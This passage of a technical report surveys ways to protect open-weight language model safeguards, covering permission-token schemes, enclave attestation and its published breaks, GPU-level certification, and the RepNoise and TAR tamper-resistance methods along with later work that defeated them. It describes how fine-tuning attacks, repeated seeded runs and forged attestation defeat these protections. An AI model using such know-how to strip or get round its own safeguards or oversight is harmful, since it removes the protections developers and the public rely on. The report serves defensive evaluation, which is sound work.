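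- **Extraction resistance.** The attacker produces a standalone model that needs no tokens. The attacker wins if, on a fresh input, its answer is within a set distance of the original model's.
- **Forgery resistance.** The attacker sees a fresh input and has to make up a token for it. The attacker wins if the protected model then gives an answer within that same distance.

A scheme is secure if every attacker with a given amount of computing time and a given $N$ wins the extraction game with at most a small, stated probability. Barak wanted this sort of definition for obfuscation. It suits a seller better than a safety team because the fresh inputs come from the model's ordinary range of uses. An attacker who wanted only the model's knowledge of nerve agents would still lose the game after copying it.

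Cheng and colleagues prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because that attacker could reconstruct the model from the answers alone. They also prove that a scheme that passes both tests exists if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for the type of model in question and nobody can forge the tokens. Building such a scheme for a language model would currently take too much computation to be feasible.

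The third result limits how many answers an owner can safely authorise. Suppose the original belongs to a known class of models whose complexity, on a standard measure, is $d$. An attacker who collects

$$N \ge C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

authorised answers to randomly drawn inputs, and picks the model in the class that fits them best, will have a copy with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. ($C$ is a constant.) The owner therefore has to keep each attacker below a limit of this form. Tolerating twice the error cuts the number of answers needed to roughly a quarter, so a rough copy is much cheaper than a good one. The calculation also assumes that the attacker starts from nothing. A real one could start from another open model and might need far fewer answers.

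The practical versions of OML each depend on a different assumption. Ordinary obfuscation adds almost no computation, but it is secure only if attackers fail to work out the code. A secure enclave requires trust in the chip and its maker. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, needs only standard mathematical assumptions. The user runs an encrypted model and gets an encrypted answer, which the owner decrypts only if the user had permission. The encryption multiplies the computation by about 1,000 to 100,000, which rules it out for large language models. Enclaves and encryption both keep the weights unreadable, so a model protected by either would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

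Permission tokens are also difficult to use for safety. If $h(x)$ hides the question, as it should when a hospital is asking about a patient, the owner can't see whether the question is dangerous. The owner could still refuse particular users or limit how much they ask, but checking the content would require another mechanism.

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, detects unauthorised use but doesn't block it. They fine-tune a model to give secret responses to secret prompts, which serve as fingerprints. Companies that host the model sign a licence, put down a deposit and report each use. Inspectors send the secret prompts to public services. If a service gives the secret response but has no record of permission for that query, the company loses its deposit. A host that skips permission for a share $a$ of its queries escapes $n$ tests with probability $(1-a)^n$, so a host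 that skips it for a tenth of them has about a 99.5% chance of getting caught within 50 tests.

Cheng and colleagues could embed around 1,000 fingerprints in a model of about 7 billion weights with little loss of accuracy. When they embedded up to 2,000, at least about half survived ordinary fine-tuning. That may be enough to make commercial hosts pay, but someone who runs the model privately has no deposit to lose and never receives an inspector's prompt.

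## Hardware that limits its owner

A program can't reliably hide a secret on a computer that an attacker controls. But a company that designs the computer can put the secret in a chip where the owner's software can't read it. Game consoles, iPhones and many cloud servers work this way, an approach called trusted computing. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a chip designed to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. In principle, an enclave could make a run-time safeguard such as a probe compulsory.

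### From a secret in the chip to a decryption key

AMD's server processors are a typical example. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how they work, which can be simplified to four steps.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret number. The chip uses it to make a signing key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for that key.
2. As software loads into the enclave, the chip computes a hash of it, a kind of checksum that is very hard to fake. This step is called measurement.
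3. The chip signs a report containing the hash. Someone far away can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and learn which software the machine has loaded. This is remote attestation.
4. If that person approves of the software, they send the enclave a decryption key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this step as a way to share one long-lived secret among many servers.

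The report also has to show which version of the chip's own firmware is running, because an attacker could reinstall an old version with a known flaw. AMD handles this with a chain of hashes. The secret number is $s_{255}$, and the chip computes each lower value from the one above it with a one-way function:

$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i).$$

Firmware version $v$ gets a signing key made from $s_v$. Someone who breaks version 3 can compute $s_2$ and $s_1$ but not $s_4$, so they can't pass off the old firmware as version 4. The scheme fails if anyone reads $s_{255}$.

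Large language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the enclave has to cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Nvidia's system, which encrypts the link between the main processor and the GPU and the links between GPUs. The GPU releases the keys for a session only after the attestation checks succeed. The weights, activations, prompts and answers then stay protected while the model runs.

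### Encrypted weights with a compulsory check

Suppose a developer wants everyone who runs its model to run it with a probe. It encrypts the weights and publishes them with an approved program containing the inference code and the probe. A hospital downloads the package and starts the program in an enclave on its own server. The chip sends its signed report to the developer's key server, which checks it and returns a key that only the enclave can read. The enclave decrypts the weights, and the probe checks every request before an answer leaves the enclave. If the hospital deletes the probe, the program's hash changes and the key server does not send the key.

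The same arrangement protects refusal training, since nobody can fine-tune weights they can't read. The developer could also approve a fine-tuning program that tests the new version before saving it in encrypted form.

In exchange, the hospital gives up most of what makes a model open. It can't examine the weights, choose its own inference code or fine-tune as it likes, and the model won't start if the developer shuts down the key server. The hospital still keeps its patients' records on its own premises, which it couldn't do with a hosted chatbot. The safeguard would hold only because the hospital no longer controls the weights and the code, so it depends on how well the chip resists tampering by its owner.

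### Twelve years for the Xbox One

Consoles are the best evidence that a chip can limit what its owner does for a long time. Microsoft launched the Xbox One in November 2013, and for years it ran only officially signed games and compatible older titles, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* (2026). Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026) reports that it took over 12 years for anyone to hack the console properly. Security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the break at a conference in early 2026, more than five years after Microsoft had launched the console's successor, so the protection was effectively permanent for a company selling games.

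Gaasedelen needed hands-on access to the console's electronics and many restarts, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts at between 100,000 and several million. Microsoft can't patch the flaw, but TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) notes that the attack works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use.

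Each Xbox owner would have to repeat the attack on their own console. That limit would help an AI developer much less than it helps Microsoft, because people can copy extracted weights as easily as a decrypted film. Microsoft also designed the Xbox assuming that its owner might attack it, while the makers of server chips did not assume this about their customers.

### Server enclaves and what their makers promised

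Chipmakers sell server enclaves mainly to companies that rent computers in the cloud and don't want the cloud provider to read their data. The main products are SGX and TDX from Intel, SEV-SNP from AMD and Confidential Computing from Nvidia. They are designed to stop an attacker who controls all the other software on the machine but doesn't open the case. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), enclave designers have tended to give up resistance to physical attacks so that enclaves can run almost as fast as unprotected software.

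*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's enclaves for personal computers supported 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, and that Intel weakened the encryption on servers partly to support a terabyte. The 70 billion weights of Llama 3.3 take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the older, stronger design could not have held them.

Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment for a physical attack on a server's memory would cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, and argue that a hobbyist could do the same. The overview *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives timings for their attack and for a related one called WireTap. SecurityWeek covered a third attack, Battering RAM, and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues described a fourth in *DDRop* (2026). Shen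 and Qin's attack needed no physical access, and neither did those in *Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL*.

| Attack | Disclosed | Access needed | Equipment and time | What attackers could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Brief physical access | $50 | Get at protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Physical | Under $1,000, under 45 minutes | Forge Intel attestation |
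| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000, about 15 minutes | Forge Intel attestation, take keys from an AMD enclave |
| Shen and Qin | May 2026 | Control of the server's software | No special equipment | Forge attestation on AMD's first SEV-SNP chips |
| DDRop | September 2026 | One brief visit, plus control of the server's software | $159 in parts | Forge Intel attestation, interfere with AMD enclaves |
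| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the server's software | No special equipment | Read and change AMD's protected memory, forge attestation |
| SKYFALL | 2026 | Control of the server's software | No special equipment | Read data from AMD enclaves |

Forged attestation is the most serious result for encrypted weights, because the developer's key server relies on the attestation report. De Meulemeester and colleagues ran software they chose on an Intel server and made it pass as a legitimate program. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer, while their AI workloads ran with no enclave protection. If the hospital could do this, the developer would send its key to an unprotected program.

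The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that a software update could not fix the memory encryption in its current chips. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

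Chipmakers' documents do exclude physical attacks, and for cloud customers the exclusion is fairly reasonable. Google's data centres have armed guards and biometric locks, so an attacker with a briefcase of equipment would struggle to reach a server. But a deployer who wants to remove a model's safeguards would use the excluded attacks, because they own the server and can work on it in private for as long as they like.

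Attacks that need only software are harder for AMD to explain, since its enclaves are meant to withstand someone who controls the server's software. Shen and Qin recovered the secret at the top of the hash chain, $s_{255}$, on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips, which let them forge a report for any firmware version. AMD replied that one of its experts saw no need to act because the attack started from a flaw the company had already disclosed. That answer is weak because the hash chain exists to stop old flaws from compromising new versions.

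AMD doesn't always hold to its exclusion of physical attacks. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 that fix a flaw requiring physical access. In November 2026, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD was building protection against physical attacks into the silicon of some products. Stronger server enclaves may therefore be possible, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out what AI developers would need to resist the most capable attackers, warns that hardware security features take years to develop.

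Fewer breaks have been published for AI accelerators than for processors. According to the same standard, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs depends on an enclave in the main processor, so a broken Intel or AMD enclave can weaken the GPU's protection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's system, found it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Outsiders have probably tested it less than the processors, so the smaller number of published breaks is only weak evidence that it is secure.

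### Attestation doesn't show who has the machine

A valid attestation report identifies the software and the type of chip, but it usually doesn't establish where the chip is or who has physical access to it. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that attackers could silently divert a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the team tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems included one that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages.

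One remedy is to check the chip's location as well. Chuang and colleagues report that some projects now accept only chips that a cloud company vouches for or that are on a list of chips in places known to be secure. Intel has designed a standard way for a data centre operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools hadn't shipped when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared.

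This would make physical attacks on encrypted weights much harder, but it would also exclude the hospital with a server in its basement, because the model would run only in data centres that the developer trusts. Customers could choose their host and would perhaps get better privacy than an ordinary hosted model offers, but they couldn't run a copy on their own hardware.

### Three proposals for AI models

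*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open models would hurt poorer countries, most of which can't train their own, and would push users towards services that nobody monitors. It proposes letting weights circulate freely and enforcing rules through chip-level attestation, using designs such as FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). Chips would log training runs and limit how much computation anyone could do without attestation.

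The scheme works only if an attacker needs a chip it covers and can't defeat its attestation. The dangerous activity must also use enough computation to exceed the limit, which is doubtful for removing safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which training on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. A limit low enough to stop that would also stop much ordinary work. Gomes doesn't expect hardware to be sufficient and would combine it with safety tests before release, legal liability and international oversight.

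*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposes that GPUs block models without a safety certificate, much as browsers warn users about websites without one. Because there is no accepted test for whether a model is safe, the certificate might only confirm that the weights are the ones the developer published. The post suggests putting the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. The check would then stop only attackers who need a recent Nvidia GPU and can't alter the software that drives it. A reply to the post recommends moving the check into the chip.

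A check built into the chip would be harder to remove than one in software, but it would still have to distinguish AI models from other programs. A GPU multiplies large tables of numbers, and the tables in a language model look much like those in a weather forecast. If the chip allows uncertified scientific programs, people will try to disguise uncertified models as scientific programs. Blocking all uncertified programs would require the certifying authority to approve nearly everything that runs on a GPU.

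Nvidia has already tried to restrict what a GPU can do. It sold cryptocurrency miners a version of its A100, a GPU widely used for AI, with most of the computing power and memory disabled. In September, Krohn (2026) reported in *FACEB13D exploit* that a group had unlocked the card's full computing power and 64 gigabytes of memory, up from the 8 or 10 that buyers got. Nvidia had a commercial reason to make those limits hard to bypass, which it would not have for a safety check.

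*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) proposes locking only a small safety component of the model, an approach it calls a partially protected release. Deployers could still fine-tune most of the weights as usual.

The component works by interfering with fine-tuning. During training, a correction signal travels backwards from the model's output and shows how to adjust each weight. Huang and colleagues add a fixed layer after the model's last ordinary one. If $h$ is the row of activations for one token and $W$ is a fixed symmetric table of numbers, the layer computes

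$$O(h) = (hWh^{\mathsf T})\,h.$$

When a correction signal $G$ arrives from the output, the layer passes back

$$2\,(Gh^{\mathsf T})\,hW + (hWh^{\mathsf T})\,G.$$

Both terms contain $hW$. Huang and colleagues choose $W$ so that $hW$ is close to zero for a set of harmful examples, so almost no correction reaches the earlier layers and they can't learn from those examples. Harmless examples mostly give larger values and train the model normally. Real examples don't separate perfectly, so the working version blocks the correction whenever a related measure falls below a threshold. Another layer reverses $W$'s effect on the activations, which keeps the model's answers almost the same.

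In six combinations of model and dataset, the rate of harmful answers changed little after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Huang and colleagues assumed an attacker with a single 80-gigabyte GPU and about 100 harmful examples. They excluded anyone who deletes, bypasses, replaces or retrains the locked part, arguing that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning.

The design's protection depends mostly on that exclusion. The model works without the added layers, as it does without a probe, and a deployer with the complete file controls whether they run. The provider would have to lock the layers in place by encrypting them or entangling them with the rest of the model, and the researchers describe their design as a mechanism for such a release, not a finished way to lock the layers. The design might still protect against people who fine-tune a model with standard tools and never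 look inside it. Against a more determined deployer, it would need an enclave or something like the entangled check that OML's designers wanted.

### User freedom, vendor power and old chips

People have long used open-weight models for research and hobby projects that no developer planned, and a chip that runs only approved versions would stop many of these projects. To avoid this, the forum post proposes restricting only models judged dangerously powerful. That would spare most hobbyists but not safety researchers, who often need to modify the most capable models. A developer could give these researchers special permission, but would then have to decide who counts as a researcher.

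The same technology can also benefit users. Replies to the post mention Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models in Nvidia's enclaves so customers can check that the host can't read their conversations. Tinfoil's customers decide which software to trust, a decision the developer makes when the weights are encrypted.

Attestation also gives the chipmaker considerable power, because everyone else relies on its signature. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys for every processor they ship, and that a government could secretly demand them, but describes this as speculative. Gomes would place AI under an international institution loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, so that no single company or country sets the rules. It could limit how chipmakers use their power, but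 it would still need their cooperation, and according to the forum post, Nvidia has little reason to build a feature that restricts what its customers can run.

Old chips are a more immediate problem for any plan to make GPUs enforce rules. Millions of people already own hardware without such checks, and Gomes notes that smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's restricted GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. The forum post's answer is that a very large future model would run efficiently only on recent chips. This is plausible, although a criminal group might accept slower answers. The argument doesn't apply to smaller models, many of which already run on ordinary laptops.

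Encrypting the weights avoids this difficulty, because a chip without an enclave can't produce the report that releases the key. But encryption protects only the models whose developers choose to use it, and a deployer who dislikes the restrictions can download a comparable model that has none.

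## RepNoise and TAR, two safeguards trained into activations

Encrypting a model's weights stops a deployer from changing them, but most open-weight models are not encrypted. Anyone can train them further, and refusal training, the usual safeguard, holds up poorly when they do. In 2024, two research teams proposed early alternatives called RepNoise and TAR, which train a model so that its activations for dangerous text are of little use to an attacker. Both teams reported strong results, but a third team had broken both safeguards by the end of that year. Researchers ran much broader comparisons in 2026.

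### Why refusal training is easy to undo

Refusal training changes whether a model answers a question more than it changes what the model knows. A model learns chemistry from the huge body of text in its original training, and most of that knowledge remains after a developer trains it to decline questions about nerve agents. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes earlier work showing that fine-tuning often adds only a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. Removing the wrapper takes far less training than teaching a model chemistry.

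*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) tested how well refusal training withstands harmful fine-tuning. The researchers took Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and attacked it by fine-tuning it on answers to questions about violent crime, animal abuse and other harms. A classifier then scored its answers to test questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The average score rose from 0.05 before the attack to 0.47 after the mildest version, which used 1,000 examples, and to about 0.74 with 10,000. More refusal training didn't help. When the researchers first trained the model on refusals to 10,000 harmful questions, even the mildest attack brought the score to 0.75.

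The team also trained probes to distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones using the model's activations. The probes were no more accurate on the attacked model than on the original. Rosati and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the attack relied on what the model had already learned about harm and added nothing new. That would explain why ten examples were enough in the experiment that Gomes cites.

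### RMU and representation rerouting

A developer could instead try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) proposed a method for this called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). The paper also introduced WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions serve as a proxy, testing expert knowledge close to the dangerous material without asking for it directly.

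RMU uses two collections of text, one for the model to forget and one for it to retain. Training pushes the activations for the first collection towards random values and keeps those for the second close to their original values. When a later prompt concerns a dangerous subject, the model's remaining layers receive nearly meaningless input. According to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), RMU takes little compute to apply because it disturbs the activations in only a few consecutive layers.

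RMU works well as long as nobody tampers with the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another small Meta model, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the preprint that introduced TAR. The model's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points. The researchers then tried to restore the lost knowledge with 28 fine-tuning attacks, and the biology score rose to 57.7% on average. New methods are still often compared with RMU, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses it as the only comparison for its larger models.

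Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breakers, trains a model to turn its activations for a harmful prompt at right angles to their original direction, so that it can't continue with the answer it would have given. This makes the model hard to trick with clever prompts as long as its weights are unchanged. But in tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, such prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time after fine-tuning attacks, compared with 72.5% for the same Llama model with only its ordinary refusal training.

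### RepNoise

Rosati and colleagues set four conditions for a defence against fine-tuning:

- **Resistance.** An attacker needs more training steps than they can afford.
- **Stability.** The model keeps its ordinary abilities.
- **Generalisation.** The defence works against harmful examples that the developer didn't have.
- **Trainability.** People can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes.

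The first condition defines protection by the effort needed to break it, as with a rated safe. The last condition rules out simply making a model that nobody can train.

RepNoise, short for representation noising, is further training that the developer carries out before release. Like all such training, it adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. Here the loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

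The term $\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the model's error in predicting the next token of harmless text, so reducing it preserves ordinary ability. The term $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise at every layer. The term $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is the model's error in predicting harmful answers, which training increases because the term has a minus sign. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two terms.

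The argument for adding noise comes from information theory. Call the harmful text $X$, the activations at some layer $Z$ and the model's output $Y$. The later layers see only $Z$, so the output can't contain more information about the text than the activations do:

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z).$$

If $Z$ were pure noise, the right-hand side would be zero and the later layers would receive no information about $X$. Rosati and colleagues use a simplified mathematical description of training to argue that reducing $I(X;Z)$ also makes fine-tuning less likely to produce a harmful model in a given time. But the inequality holds for one fixed set of weights. An attacker changes the weights, and with them the activations, so the inequality can't guarantee that the information stays inaccessible.

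Experiments suggested that RepNoise had to change the model's early layers to work. When the first ten of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 32 layers were held fixed, the safeguard gave no protection. Holding layers 20 to 31 fixed made little difference. Raising the error on harmful answers without adding noise mostly changed the last few layers, and stronger attacks undid it. The noise was not enough on its own either, since a model trained without $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$, the term that raises this error, was even easier to attack than the original.

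The full method did far better than anything else the team tried. After six attacks with up to 10,000 harmful examples, the protected model's harmfulness score was between 0.08 and 0.13, while the unprotected model's was between 0.47 and 0.74. Qi and colleagues summarise this as the model still refusing over 90% of harmful test questions. Its MMLU score was 45%, compared with 46% before, and it learned harmless tasks about as well as the original. However, it became more cautious, fully answering 71% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, down from 88%.

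The paper also reports cases where RepNoise failed. More aggressive fine-tuning than in the main tests raised the score to 0.74, as did an attack with just 100 examples from a different collection of harmful questions. With 100 examples from the collection used to train the defence, the score was only 0.06. A developer would therefore have to anticipate the kinds of material attackers might use. Results also depended heavily on the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. With one seed RepNoise withstood longer attacks than usual, but with another it failed against an attack that it withstood in the main results.

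One finding in the appendix weakens the explanation of how RepNoise works. In an early version, the probes found clearly less information about harm in the activations, as the theory predicts. The version used for the main results had a much smaller $\beta$, because that setting resisted attacks better. On that version, the probes' average accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points lower than on the original model, a difference that chance could explain. However, these probes show only whether a model can recognise harmful text, not everything it knows about the subject.

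### TAR

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, takes a more direct approach. The developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model until they stop working.

1. Start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use a method similar to RMU, which steers the activations for dangerous text towards random directions.
2. Copy the model and attack the copy with a short burst of fine-tuning.
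3. Measure how much dangerous ability the attack has recovered.
4. Adjust the original so that the same attack would recover less, while preserving its ordinary abilities.
5. Repeat with a range of attacks.

The objective puts these steps into one expression:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}).$$

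Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\min_\theta$ means that training adjusts them to make the whole expression as small as possible. $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of rehearsed attacks, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights that one of them produces. The safety loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, measured on a set of dangerous texts $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$, is low when the attack has failed. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the attacks.

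The second half of the objective protects the model's ordinary abilities. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the model's error on harmless texts, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$, plus a penalty for moving its activations on those texts away from their values after step 1. The two $\lambda$s balance safety against usefulness. If $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ were zero, training could satisfy the objective by making the model useless.

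Step 4 is difficult because an attack is a long chain of adjustments, and calculating exactly how a small change to the original model would alter the final result would take too much computation. TAR instead approximates the attack as a fixed shift, $\text{attack}(\theta) = \theta + \delta$. The training program calculates which correction would make the attacked copy safer and applies it to the original model.

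The choice of safety loss mattered too. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried a loss that maximizes the attacker's prediction error. The error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fell again, so the attacker only had to continue. They switched to a loss that rewards entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens. An attacked copy with very high entropy is close to guessing. With this loss, the rehearsed attacks failed from beginning to end.

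These rehearsals lasted only 64 steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues nevertheless tested the safeguard against 28 attacks and reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. On average, the attacks raised the biology score of the protected Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 24.0% to 31.3%, far below the unprotected model's 70.5%. The chemistry and cybersecurity scores after attacks were 27.6% and 29.5%, also close to guessing. The safeguard lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 12 points, which Tamirisa and colleagues called a modest trade-off.

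The TAR team also reported that two of the 28 attacks worked. Both used a common kind of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The team expected that later work could easily fix this. A version of TAR meant to protect refusals was much less effective, cutting the success rate of manipulative prompts after fine-tuning from 72.5% to 63.9%.

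### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, tested the two teams' released models. They used the original code and mostly kept to the kinds of attack that each team claimed its safeguard could withstand. They also checked their understanding of the methods with both teams.

The original RepNoise code presented the attacker's examples in the same order every time, so repeating a test always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. They repeated three of the TAR attacks in the same way.

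| Safeguard and measure | Protected model before attack | After attack, as first reported | After attack, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, harmfulness from 0 to 1, two stronger attack levels | 0.05 | 0.10 to 0.13 | Almost the same as the unprotected model |
| TAR, score on WMDP biology questions, three attacks | About 25% | Near 25% for two attacks, about 45% for the third | Over 60% for all three |

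The published figures were within the range of the new runs, so neither team had misreported its results. But each had reported one of several possible outcomes, and some of the others were much worse.

Qi and colleagues also replaced each team's own fine-tuning program with a widely used one. This made the attacks more reliable and left the RepNoise model as vulnerable as a model with no defence. A slight change to the training schedule made attacks on TAR succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues traced TAR's earlier resistance to the opening steps of fine-tuning, where it made the attacker's error spike and disrupted the training. Attacks that avoided the spike recovered most of the lost knowledge. TAR's designers had chosen their safety loss to avoid much the same problem, in which a defence acts only at the start of training.

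In the published version of their study, Qi and colleagues add that 75.3% of the questions in RepNoise's test set also appeared in its training data. Rosati and colleagues had described the test questions as unseen. The overlap doesn't explain why the defence failed in the repeated runs, but it makes the original scores weak evidence of how well the defence works on new questions.

### Why a lucky run matters

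In many experiments, chance variation is a nuisance that researchers deal with by taking an average. Averages suit the question of accidents, since a company that fine-tunes a model once for its own purposes will usually get a typical result. An attacker, however, can repeat an attack and keep the best outcome. If one run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent runs is

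$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose $p$ is 20%. A researcher who tests the defence once will probably see it hold, but an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of breaking it. The attacker can check each result by asking the model a few questions, and only has to succeed once to upload a broken copy that anyone can download. Defenders can't control which seeds attackers use, so Qi and colleagues recommend repeating every test with several seeds and reporting the worst result.

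Five runs are much better than one, but they can't establish that a safeguard is secure. If an attack worked 45% of the time, the safeguard would survive all five runs about one time in twenty. Five runs were enough for Qi and colleagues because they were looking for failures, and a single failure shows that a defence can break.

Averaging over different attacks hides failures in a similar way. In TAR's biology tests, 20 of the 28 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset, and only two were of the kind that defeated TAR. If 26 attacks left the score at 28% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be 31%. That would look like a success, even though an attacker could use either of those two attacks to recover nearly all the lost capability.

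### Knowledge that was still there

A low WMDP score is supposed to mean that a model has lost dangerous knowledge. In the standard test, the model is given a question with four possible answers, and its choice is the answer letter to which it assigns the highest probability of coming next. The first TAR model scored about 25%, no better than guessing.

Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format. The model then tended to write out its answers, so they had people and GPT-4o read the full text to determine which option it had chosen. The score rose above 45%. Nobody had altered the weights, so much of the knowledge had been available to anyone who used the model as a chatbot.

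TAR's developers had meanwhile found that the harmless texts used to train the first model included many about biology, so training had protected some of the knowledge it was meant to suppress. They released a corrected model, and changing the format no longer raised its score. Most of the findings by Qi and colleagues, including those on repeated attacks, concern the corrected model.

Harmless fine-tuning provided a second check, since training a model on something else shouldn't bring back knowledge it has really lost. Yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. The corrected TAR model largely regained its biology score after training on texts from the set it was supposed to retain. Qi and colleagues conclude that researchers should be careful about calling such methods "unlearning", since the information may still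 be in the model. Another team reached a similar conclusion about other unlearning methods around the same time.

These results fit the finding about RepNoise's probes. Both safeguards seem to have made the knowledge harder to access without removing much of it. This is an improvement on a refusal, but further training can suddenly restore access.

### The cost to ordinary users

Tamirisa and colleagues measured the ordinary abilities of their unlearning model mainly with MMLU, where the model answers with only a letter. Qi and colleagues used a wider range of tests and got these results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (in percentages).

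| Test | No safeguard | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (Sorry-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

A model that loses ten points on MMLU might still be worth using, but not one that solves fewer than 5% of school mathematics problems. The protected models answered many questions with nonsense, which MMLU largely fails to detect because it scores only the choice of a single letter. They had also become more willing to answer harmful requests in general, perhaps because the new training had overwritten some of their earlier refusal training.

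Correcting the mistake in the first TAR model made its answers to harmless questions more garbled. Qi and colleagues asked 100 such questions about biology, including what microbiology is, and measured how improbable the answers were according to GPT-2, an older language model. The unprotected model scored 3.8, the first TAR model 5.0 and the corrected one 16.4, where higher is worse. This makes the corrected model's low WMDP score harder to interpret, because a model that can't explain microbiology may do badly on questions about dangerous biology even if its training didn't precisely remove dangerous knowledge.

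### The defenders' side

Both teams had published many of the weaknesses themselves. Rosati and colleagues described the dependence on random seeds, and Tamirisa and colleagues listed the two attacks that worked. Both teams also released their models, which made the re-evaluation possible. Companies that sell white-box cryptography usually keep their designs secret, so outsiders are much less likely to find the flaws.

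Qi and colleagues credit both methods as early contributions and accept that these may make some attacks harder. But in their published abstract, they caution against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. They also see value in safeguards that protect only against accidental damage, as long as developers don't claim more than that.

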